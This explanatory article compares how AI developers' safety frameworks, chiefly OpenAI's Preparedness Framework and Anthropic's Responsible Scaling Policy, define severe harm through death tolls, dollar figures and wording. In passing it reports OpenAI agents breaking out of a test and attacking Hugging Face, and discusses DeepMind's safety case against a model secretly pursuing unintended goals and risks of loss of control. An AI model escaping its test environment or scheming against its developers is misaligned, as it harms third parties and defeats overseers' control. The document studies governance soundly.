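# How AI developers' safety frameworks define severe harm, in deaths, dollars or words

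## What does a definition of severe harm do in a safety framework?

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which extreme risks it assesses and what it will do if a model could pose them. These risks include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on a power grid, and an AI system that its developer can no longer control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve companies: those three plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Companies often rewrite their frameworks,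 and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone.

Most of these companies also have policies for ordinary risks. The safety framework is an extra layer for the gravest ones, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer therefore needs a way to decide which harms are grave enough for its framework to cover. Its severity anchor is the size of harm it states for this purpose. Some developers give a number of deaths or dollars, and others use a comparison or a phrase. The Forum found no standard numerical definition across the industry.

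### What the companies promised in Seoul

Much of the pressure to publish safety frameworks came from an AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and by METR's count four more have joined since. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company committed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

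The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which "severe risks", without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". The text doesn't define "severe" or give a figure for it, so a company can keep this promise without stating how many deaths make a risk severe. The companies do have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Under a closing note, they can base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model runs, provided that someone can check whether a model has crossed them.

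At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The question of where to set them was still open in November 2026, when a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of ten gaps.

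METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found no framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use for "catastrophic risk", a term for which the law has its own figures.

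### Severity, likelihood and capability

People discussing safety frameworks tend to confuse how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, and what a model can do.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. A severity anchor gives only the severity. A line at 1,000 deaths doesn't specify whether the company would accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of such an event. Older industries usually specify both. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Some regulators draw a curve that limits the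 yearly frequency of accidents killing at least a given number of people, and the limit falls as the number of deaths rises.

A model may be able to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, but that ability harms no one unless someone with the intent and a laboratory asks. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because the outcome also depends on how many malicious people there are, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Developers rely on capability anyway because they can test for it, while risk is much harder to estimate. Participants at the AI Action Summit attributed this difficulty to the lack of past incidents and the generality of the technology, according to an OECD.AI account that shares its title with Koessler's paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss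 thresholds for it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability thresholds, used as a proxy for risk, mainly capture whether harm is possible rather than how likely it is, even where a developer has linked the thresholds to harm scenarios.

### From 1,000 deaths to a safeguard

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, decides that its framework covers events that kill at least 1,000 people. The figure has a precedent in Britain's National Risk Register, which, the Frontier Model Forum notes, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

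Tarn's specialists then write four threat models, each describing a path from a model's abilities to a harm. In the first, a lone graduate uses the model to grow and release a contagious pathogen, killing tens of thousands of people. In the second, a small group makes a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing perhaps 200. In the third, hackers shut down a regional power grid for two weeks in January, and the specialists disagree about the death toll, with estimates from 300 to 3,000. In the fourth, a wave of automated fraud against pensioners costs billions but kills almost no one.

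The line matters most at this step. It keeps the pathogen in the framework and excludes the nerve agent and the fraud, while the power grid's inclusion depends on whose estimate Tarn believes. With a line at 100 deaths, the nerve agent would be included, and so would the grid, whichever estimate Tarn believed. With a line at 10,000, only the pathogen would remain. A precise line is hard to apply to imprecise estimates. The Forum concedes that most estimates of AI risk are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. Severity is also only one criterion for including a risk. The Forum lists three other features of risks that suit a framework: the model adds something that existing tools do not, there is a credible path to the harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI has five criteria of its own.

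Next, Tarn works backwards from the pathogen to what a model would have to be able to do for this harm to occur. Google DeepMind describes its version of this step as finding the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Tarn settles on a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards: the model can give someone with an undergraduate biology degree enough help to produce and release a known pathogen. This threshold leaves out the 1,000 deaths. Real thresholds differ on whether they include the scale of harm. One of DeepMind's, in the version METR excerpted, still refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's equivalent from May 2025 concerned significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons,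 and did not specify a scale of harm.

Tarn then tests the model. It might give the model exam questions on laboratory protocols, or run an uplift trial, which compares how far one group of novices gets with the model and another gets without it. Anthropic did both kinds of test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes. The results are scores and percentages, such as assisted novices finishing 60% of the steps. Testers don't need the company's death toll to interpret them, and would do the same work if the threshold for severe harm were 10,000 deaths. At this stage, developers are concerned with whether the model has the ability. In 2025 several of them announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out its having crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

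If Tarn's model crosses the threshold, the company blocks certain biology requests, watches for suspicious accounts and guards the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) against theft. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model, and to do that it has to know what harm it is risking. OpenAI's framework refers to severe harm again at this point, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". It doesn't give a number for "sufficiently", and it is a separate question whether such figures have ever changed a decision.

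The links between these steps are weak in the real documents too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for its definition of severe harm but criticized its capability thresholds for having no explicit connection to that definition. The Future of Life Institute (2025) likewise found that OpenAI had not explained how it arrived at those thresholds. Koessler and colleagues see this connection as the main reason to have a common unit. If a company derives both its biology threshold and its cyber threshold from the same expected number of deaths, it can allocate its safety effort consistently. Thresholds set without that exercise may correspond to quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

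Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not find out what "severe harm" meant in the safety case. DeepMind had elsewhere left it to society to decide what counts as severe. The reviewers replied that the developer has to state the scale until society agrees on one. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

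DeepMind's case rests partly on the premise that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Whether that premise is defensible depends on how much damage counts as severe, a figure DeepMind had not given. The reviewers answered with two examples. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad code release. If severe harm starts at $1 billion, the CrowdStrike outage disproves the premise. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own threshold, although they present it as an especially clear case. The British losses from CrowdStrike fall far below OpenAI's threshold, which is in the hundreds of billions.

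### Counts, comparisons and descriptions

A count is the easiest anchor to recognise. OpenAI refers to "thousands of people" and "hundreds of billions of dollars", and xAI also gives figures for deaths and damage. Counts are usually less exact than they look, though. "Thousands" could begin at 2,000 or at 5,000, and the graders who gave OpenAI partial credit wanted to know how many thousands it meant. Koessler and colleagues treat ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths as semi-quantitative, between a number and a verbal description. Scales also differ in where their top level starts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets its highest level of physical harm at more than one million deaths.

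A comparison defines the size of a harm by reference to something readers already know, such as a past disaster. Suppose Tarn had written "an event on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage". Everyone would have a picture of it, but some might think of the 8.5 million machines, others of the money, and others of the fact that it all happened in one day. The developer would have to specify which feature it means, and that would nearly amount to giving a count. OpenAI uses a similar form for weapons. Its highest biological threshold includes new threats comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent", the category that US health authorities use for the most dangerous pathogens.

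A description uses words alone. DeepMind researchers have described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The US emergency agency FEMA similarly defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". Descriptions can cover harms that are hard to count, such as the collapse of public trust or of an election. But two careful people can apply the same description to the same event and disagree, with nothing in the text to settle it.

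### The qualifiers

The words around an anchor can change its reach as much as the figure itself.

Whether a definition counts injuries as well as deaths can change which events qualify as severe. A chemical release that kills 150 people and puts 3,000 in hospital falls far below Tarn's threshold, which counts only deaths. If Tarn had written "killed or seriously injured", the same release would reach about three times the threshold. OpenAI counts "death or grave injury" together, so the result depends on what "grave" means. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case counted deaths and casualties separately.

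Financial harm can also be split, into property damage and wider economic loss. If attackers freeze a country's card payments for ten days, the property damage may be a few ruined servers, while the lost trade runs to billions. The attack would fall below a threshold for property damage but might meet one for all economic loss. The survey of 272 experts has separate columns for these losses, although both reach their top level at $100 billion.

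A single-incident rule requires the deaths or losses to come from one event. Ziosi and colleagues describe a typical cyber risk in which criminals use AI to harvest email addresses, write malicious software and send convincing messages to small firms. Suppose 5,000 such attacks each cause $400,000 in losses. The total is $2 billion, but none of the attacks would count under a single-incident rule with a $1 billion threshold. It is unclear whether they should count as one incident if all 5,000 used the same tool from the same model on the same weekend, so a developer with this rule also needs to define "incident".

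The last qualifier concerns harm that would not have happened without the model. If a group could have killed 900 people with textbooks and a search engine, and the model raises that to 1,300, the total is above Tarn's line but the model added only 400 deaths. The number added also depends on the developer's baseline. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical threats uses the tools available in 2021. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Microsoft compared its models with whatever was currently available, including models that anyone can download. The Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If four companies each released a model that added 300 expected deaths, the models would add 1,200 in total without any of them crossing a line at 1,000.

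## Why does OpenAI count thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars?

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Both include the dollar figure, but only version 2 includes the casualty figure.

### From "many individuals" to thousands

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered "catastrophic risk", which a footnote defined as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage, or lead to the death or "severe harm" of "many individuals". The definition included existential risk, which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It gave a rough figure for economic damage but none for people, so "many" could mean forty deaths or forty thousand.

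Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) switched from the term "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The part about money hardly changed from the 2023 version, but the part about people now comes first and gives a rough number. The 2023 version used "severe harm" for what happened to an individual, while version 2 uses it for the whole disaster. The older term still appears in an appendix, where the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews risky releases, weighs evidence of "catastrophic risk".

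OpenAI raised its threshold for severe harm if "many" in the old definition meant a few hundred people, and lowered it if "many" meant tens of thousands. The new definition isn't among the twelve key changes OpenAI lists in the version 2 change log.

Harm is severe if it meets either half of the definition. An attack that kills nobody can qualify if it costs enough, and because OpenAI wrote "economic damage" rather than property damage, lost trade and shut factories presumably count. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or to occur within a set time. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI seems willing to add harms together. It studies whether a model could survive and copy itself while committing illegal acts that "collectively" amount to severe harm, and it describes the risk at its lower biological threshold as attacks becoming more frequent as well as more likely.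 Even if harms are added together, it would take half a million cyberattacks, each costing a small firm $400,000, to reach $200 billion, the lowest sum that "hundreds of billions" can naturally mean.

### The reason OpenAI gives

In the footnote that defines severe harm, OpenAI writes that it set a high bar for the framework so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It says its other safety measures deal with a broad range of risks, many of them less severe.

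One reasonable argument for a high bar is that the framework can require OpenAI to hold back a finished model or stop developing one, which are expensive responses to a problem that a usage policy or an account ban could contain. If the framework covered every harm a chatbot can contribute to, the staff who run its tests and write its reports would also have less time for risks such as pandemics.

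OpenAI's reason for setting a high threshold doesn't justify this particular one, since $50 billion or a trillion would also be high. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose thousands of people rather than hundreds, or why it treats thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars as equivalent. Attention "commensurate with their magnitude" could also mean a sliding scale, on which a risk of 500 deaths gets somewhat less attention than a risk of 5,000. OpenAI instead uses a cut-off and covers risks below it with other policies. The footnote doesn't describe how much attention those policies give to a risk that falls just short.

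OpenAI also doesn't explain how to judge "grave injury". Version 2 has no list of such injuries and no test for them. Suppose an engineered flu kills 400 people and puts 6,000 in intensive care, and nearly all of the 6,000 recover within a month. The outbreak is severe harm if a grave injury is one that threatens life, but it falls well short if the injury has to be permanent. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, so its members probably make this judgement in practice.

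OpenAI's other statements from that period do little to explain the two figures. In February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) announced that a revised framework would bring "refinements to our risk thresholds", without describing them. The blog post that accompanied version 2, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and used the phrase "severe harm" throughout, but gave neither figure. In version 2 itself, OpenAI gave four reasons for the update: stronger models would need more planning, releases were becoming more frequent, more companies were building such models, and a year of experience had clarified how to prioritise risks. Only the last is relevant to where to set a threshold, and it doesn't explain the choice of figures.

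In 2023 OpenAI chose its risk categories by asking what minimal set of "tripwires" would catch every catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. In 2025 it introduced explicit criteria for keeping or dropping a category, and one of them was severity. The 2023 wording, "many individuals", is too vague to serve as a severity threshold. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI kept its 2023 dollar figure and added a matching order of magnitude for people so that it could use the definition to filter categories. This is an inference from the two texts, and it doesn't explain the size of either figure.

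### Five criteria, of which severity is one

When OpenAI decides that a model ability carries a real risk of severe harm, it can place the ability in one of two groups. For a Tracked Category, it tests major new models and prepares safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. For a Research Category, it commits to studying the threat and working out how to measure it. An ability belongs in a Tracked Category if the risk meets all five of these criteria, which OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed:

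- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area would produce severe harm, as the footnote defines it.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline.
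- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI doesn't publish a score for each category, but its text has enough to reconstruct one. The causal path has five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and OpenAI has tests written by domain experts for each, including questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. This makes the harm plausible and measurable. On severity, OpenAI writes of "millions of deaths" from a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US category. Whether the harm is net new depends on who is acting. A state laboratory could make a known pathogen without AI, but the outcome is still new if a person with basic technical training can now do it. OpenAI also expects "few available societal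 safeguards" against a novel agent, and the beta version noted that vaccines for such agents would be much weaker or nonexistent.

OpenAI's beta framework tracked nuclear and radiological threats alongside chemical and biological ones, but version 2 moved the nuclear and radiological threats to a Research Category. The reason can't be that nuclear weapons kill too few people, and OpenAI puts nuclear research ahead of radiological research because it thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe. It argues that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI doesn't name the tracking criterion that nuclear weapons fail, but the last point suggests "measurable", and the physical obstacles weigh against "plausible". It still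 trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they do, but version 2 has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear capabilities.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticizes this result using affordance analysis, which examines what a policy text requests, encourages or leaves open. It finds that OpenAI requests evaluations of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, only research on nuclear and radiological ones, and neither evaluations nor research for lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives. Some of these might well fail one of the five criteria. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that textbooks already explain conventional explosives. But the framework doesn't discuss them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI ruled them out under the criteria or never considered them.

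OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research, although its route to thousands of casualties is indirect. OpenAI describes the risk as a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It calls this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and has dedicated tests for it. But beyond the word "severely", the framework does not establish how severe the harm would be, and it gives no scenario leading from faster research to a particular toll. Including a harm that nobody can count makes the filter looser than the footnote suggests, though one could argue that loss of control over AI systems could kill far more people than any other risk on the list, and that nobody can estimate the number in advance. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision, partly because of the severe-harm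 definition. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the removal in its headline.

OpenAI also applies the severity criterion to whole areas of capability, so one sufficiently deadly scenario is enough to include less deadly ones in the same area. It considers chemical weapons potentially less severe than biological ones, but it tracks both in a single category, giving priority to biological tests and using the results as indicators for the whole category. A nerve agent that might kill 200 people is therefore in the same Tracked Category as pathogens that might kill millions. The category's thresholds refer to "known biological or chemical threats" and set no minimum number of victims.

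### High, Critical and "millions of deaths"

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defines High as a capability level that significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical as one that brings a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". The levels differ in the novelty of the threat, but both definitions refer to the same severe harm, so in principle a High model and a Critical one could lead to the same number of deaths.

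Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs strong security, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

The framework has a column for the "associated risk of severe harm" at each threshold. Condensed, the entries are:

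| Category and level | What the model can do | Harm that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | "Millions of deaths" and major disruption of public life |
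| Cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Catastrophe" if one actor hacks military or industrial systems |
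| AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None directly; a sign that AI research may be starting to accelerate |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research | New risks appear faster than people can oversee them, including loss of control |

Only one of the six entries contains a number. The graders in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* complained that OpenAI's thresholds had no explicit connection to its definition of severe harm, and the paper quotes the three Critical entries as examples. The complaint is largely fair. The column heading makes the connection, but the entries under it don't show that a given ability would lead to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A reader could accept that a High model would lead to more cyberattacks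 and still not know whether the added losses would be $3 billion or $300 billion.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, but the figure in its Critical biological entry is about a thousand times higher. The history of that entry suggests that the larger figure describes how bad one scenario could be, and isn't a second line for Critical risks. OpenAI wrote in the beta that a new agent on the scale of the top US category could cause "millions of deaths", sixteen months before it put a casualty figure in its definition of severe harm. Version 2 kept the estimate and added a remark about the lack of societal safeguards. A model doesn't have to threaten a million lives to count as Critical, and the Critical cyber threshold has no death toll.

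OpenAI separates its High and Critical levels by novelty, so the stricter requirements don't always go with the larger expected death toll. Smallpox is a known agent in the top US category, and a release could kill enormous numbers of people. A model that helps a novice make it reaches High. A model that helps an expert design a new agent of similar danger reaches Critical, even if the new agent would spread less well. (A model that could make smallpox by itself, through connected laboratory equipment, would also be Critical.) The distinction makes some sense, since societies have vaccines and plans for some known threats.

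The beta was stricter on this point. OpenAI rated a model Critical if it gave meaningfully improved help that let anyone create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, reasoning that this would "maximally extend accessibility". Version 2 drops that condition and places help with known threats under High. The beta's High level also covered a model that let an expert develop a new but weak threat, which OpenAI treated as an early sign of worse ones. Version 2 has no equivalent in either level. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold became easier to reach, changing from unknown flaws "across all software projects" to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The sentence on consequences softened slightly, from "would lead to catastrophe" to "could lead to catastrophe".

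OpenAI also changed what the levels rate. The 2023 framework had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI rated models both before and after mitigations. It could release a model only if the score after mitigations was Medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that score was High or lower. It called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. Version 2 dropped Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work, and made High and Critical ratings of capability. Safeguards no longer lower a model's level, and OpenAI decides separately whether a High model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

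OpenAI also uses severe harm to limit an exception to these requirements. It may relax them if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* reads this clause as encouragement to tolerate more dangerous deployments. The conditions make that reading a little harsh, but the last one depends on OpenAI's own estimate. If a rival has already raised the risk, OpenAI could conclude that its own release adds little more, even when thousands of lives are at stake.

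### The rewrite that began in August 2026

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

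On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was apparently close to the Critical cyber threshold. Axios noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. The biological and cyber entries show that this is true of much of the Critical level, but the casualty figure dates from 2025.

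OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was vaguer about the framework. The company wrote that it "will evolve" the document and needed an approach that went beyond it. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and the security of the environments in which it trains models. The post didn't mention the definition of severe harm or suggest that OpenAI thought its threshold was in the wrong place. OpenAI was concerned that a model could do damage during training and internal testing, before any release.

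Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, using the version 2 wording of the threshold. OpenAI had not published the update it had expected to make before reaching this point. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised "the risk of severe harm" and gave no estimate of deaths or dollars.

Later statements have also been about safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. OpenAI said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this would be a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal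 use and public release. As of early December 2026, version 2 appears to be the latest published Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm is still the one from April 2025.

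## Why did Anthropic drop its figures for deaths and damage?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation and gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example. OpenAI's beta framework used the same dollar figure three months later, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a casualty figure, also in the thousands. Anthropic had removed both of its figures six months earlier. Anthropic now describes catastrophic risk in words and, for one kind of weapon, by comparison with COVID-19. Its changelogs don't mention the removal, so any account of the reasons is partly inference.

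### The 2023 definition

The figures were an example rather than a strict minimum. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it had events of that magnitude in mind and would use "catastrophe" for them throughout the policy. It added that the worst catastrophes could be much larger. The word "events" suggests single incidents, although Anthropic didn't rule out adding smaller ones together.

Anthropic attached two conditions. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be something that wouldn't have happened without the model.

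Anthropic can't have used "directly" to mean that no human acts in between, because it named deliberate misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, as one of its main sources of catastrophic risk. The footnote contrasts direct damage with "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". Deaths caused by a terrorist following a model's instructions would therefore count. If AI-written posts put people off vaccines and thousands died over the next decade, those deaths probably wouldn't count, even if the terrorist had killed just as many people. Anthropic called these broader processes important but left them outside the policy.

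For the other condition, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. It might relax a model's safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because a rival had released an equally dangerous model.

Anthropic's policy used its definition of catastrophe to sort models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. An ASL-1 model posed no risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but wasn't yet reliable enough to be useful to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful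 models if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level.

Because "catastrophe" had a stated size, a reader could apply the figures to each of these sentences. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it made an attack that would kill 5,000 people substantially more likely, but not, at least on grounds of misuse, if it only did so for an attack that would kill 40. The words "for example" and "substantially" left Anthropic plenty of discretion, but an outsider could still argue with the company about a particular case.

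### The figures disappear in October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it no longer said how large that harm would be, either beside the promise or in the thresholds. The weapons threshold was now the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic justified the stronger safeguards by citing the number of people who could then cause "this sort of damage", without saying how much damage it meant.

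Version 2.2, from May 2025, doesn't contain a figure or a definition either. The glossary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines twelve terms, but not catastrophic harm. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 describe new capability thresholds and a narrower security standard. Anthropic therefore almost certainly removed the figures in the October 2024 rewrite.

Removing the figures lowered the bar for some harms and raised it for others. If a chemistry graduate used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people on a train, the attack would be far smaller than the events Anthropic had in mind in 2023. Under version 2.0, a model that could help the graduate do this crossed the threshold, because the threshold covered CBRN weapons of any size. If hackers used a model to do $300 billion of damage to a country's ports and banks, the attack would match the 2023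 example, but version 2.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic put them on a list of capabilities that it would investigate and that might require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic came closest to explaining the lack of a figure in a footnote to the weapons threshold, where it wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The footnote is about what a model can do and doesn't mention the size of a catastrophe. Anthropic kept a list of the CBRN abilities that worried it, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. It may well have ranked those abilities by how many people they could help to kill, but the public can't check.

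The changelog for version 2.0 describes a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and explains why Anthropic removed other numbers. Anthropic had committed to using 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities during tests, and to keeping a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. It replaced both commitments with general requirements because specific methods could become outdated. That reason doesn't apply well to a death toll, which doesn't go out of date as a test method does. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also credited a year of experience and the risk management practices of other high-consequence industries. Some of those industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, put numbers on the accidents they are trying to prevent.

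A more convincing explanation is that Anthropic no longer had much use for the figures. In 2023 it sorted models by how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, so it had to define a catastrophe. In 2024 it sorted them by what they could do, which testers can judge without a figure for deaths. At the same time, Anthropic added a threshold for models that automate AI research. The danger there is that AI abilities grow faster than anyone can evaluate them, which a count of direct deaths measures poorly.

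This explanation is an inference from the two texts, and it doesn't account for everything. Anthropic kept the word "catastrophic" in its requirements for safeguards, where a figure would still have been useful. For instance, expert testers had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause "catastrophic harm". A less charitable reading is that Anthropic dropped the figures because publishing them makes a company easier to hold to account. Nothing in the policy or its changelogs supports that reading or rules it out.

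### Catastrophe in its plain meaning

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, this time including a definition. In a footnote to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says catastrophic risk generally refers to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it. Anthropic addresses the specific figures set by laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework.

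Anthropic says it keeps the legal figures out because it wants the policy to cover its main measures against the risks it prioritises, without expanding to address every legal obligation. That is sensible, since a company operating under several laws would otherwise need several definitions in one policy. But it only explains why Anthropic didn't adopt a particular law's figures, not why it has none of its own. SB 53 can't have been the original reason either, because California's governor signed it in September 2025, almost a year after Anthropic had dropped its 2023 figures.

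The footnote is also hard to apply. In ordinary English, an attack that kills 3,000 people is a catastrophe, but both of Anthropic's examples are far larger, and so are "the most severe potential harms". Someone who relies on the ordinary meaning could set the threshold at thousands of deaths, close to where it was in 2023, while someone who relies on the examples could set it at the collapse of governments or the extinction of humanity.

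Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic sometimes seems to mean harm smaller than its examples. One threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" that people with basic technical backgrounds could make. A chemical weapon made by a few such people probably could not destabilise global systems, so if the examples set the minimum, the word "chemical" would have almost no effect. The threshold more naturally covers an attack such as the release of a nerve agent in a full stadium, which would kill perhaps a few thousand people.

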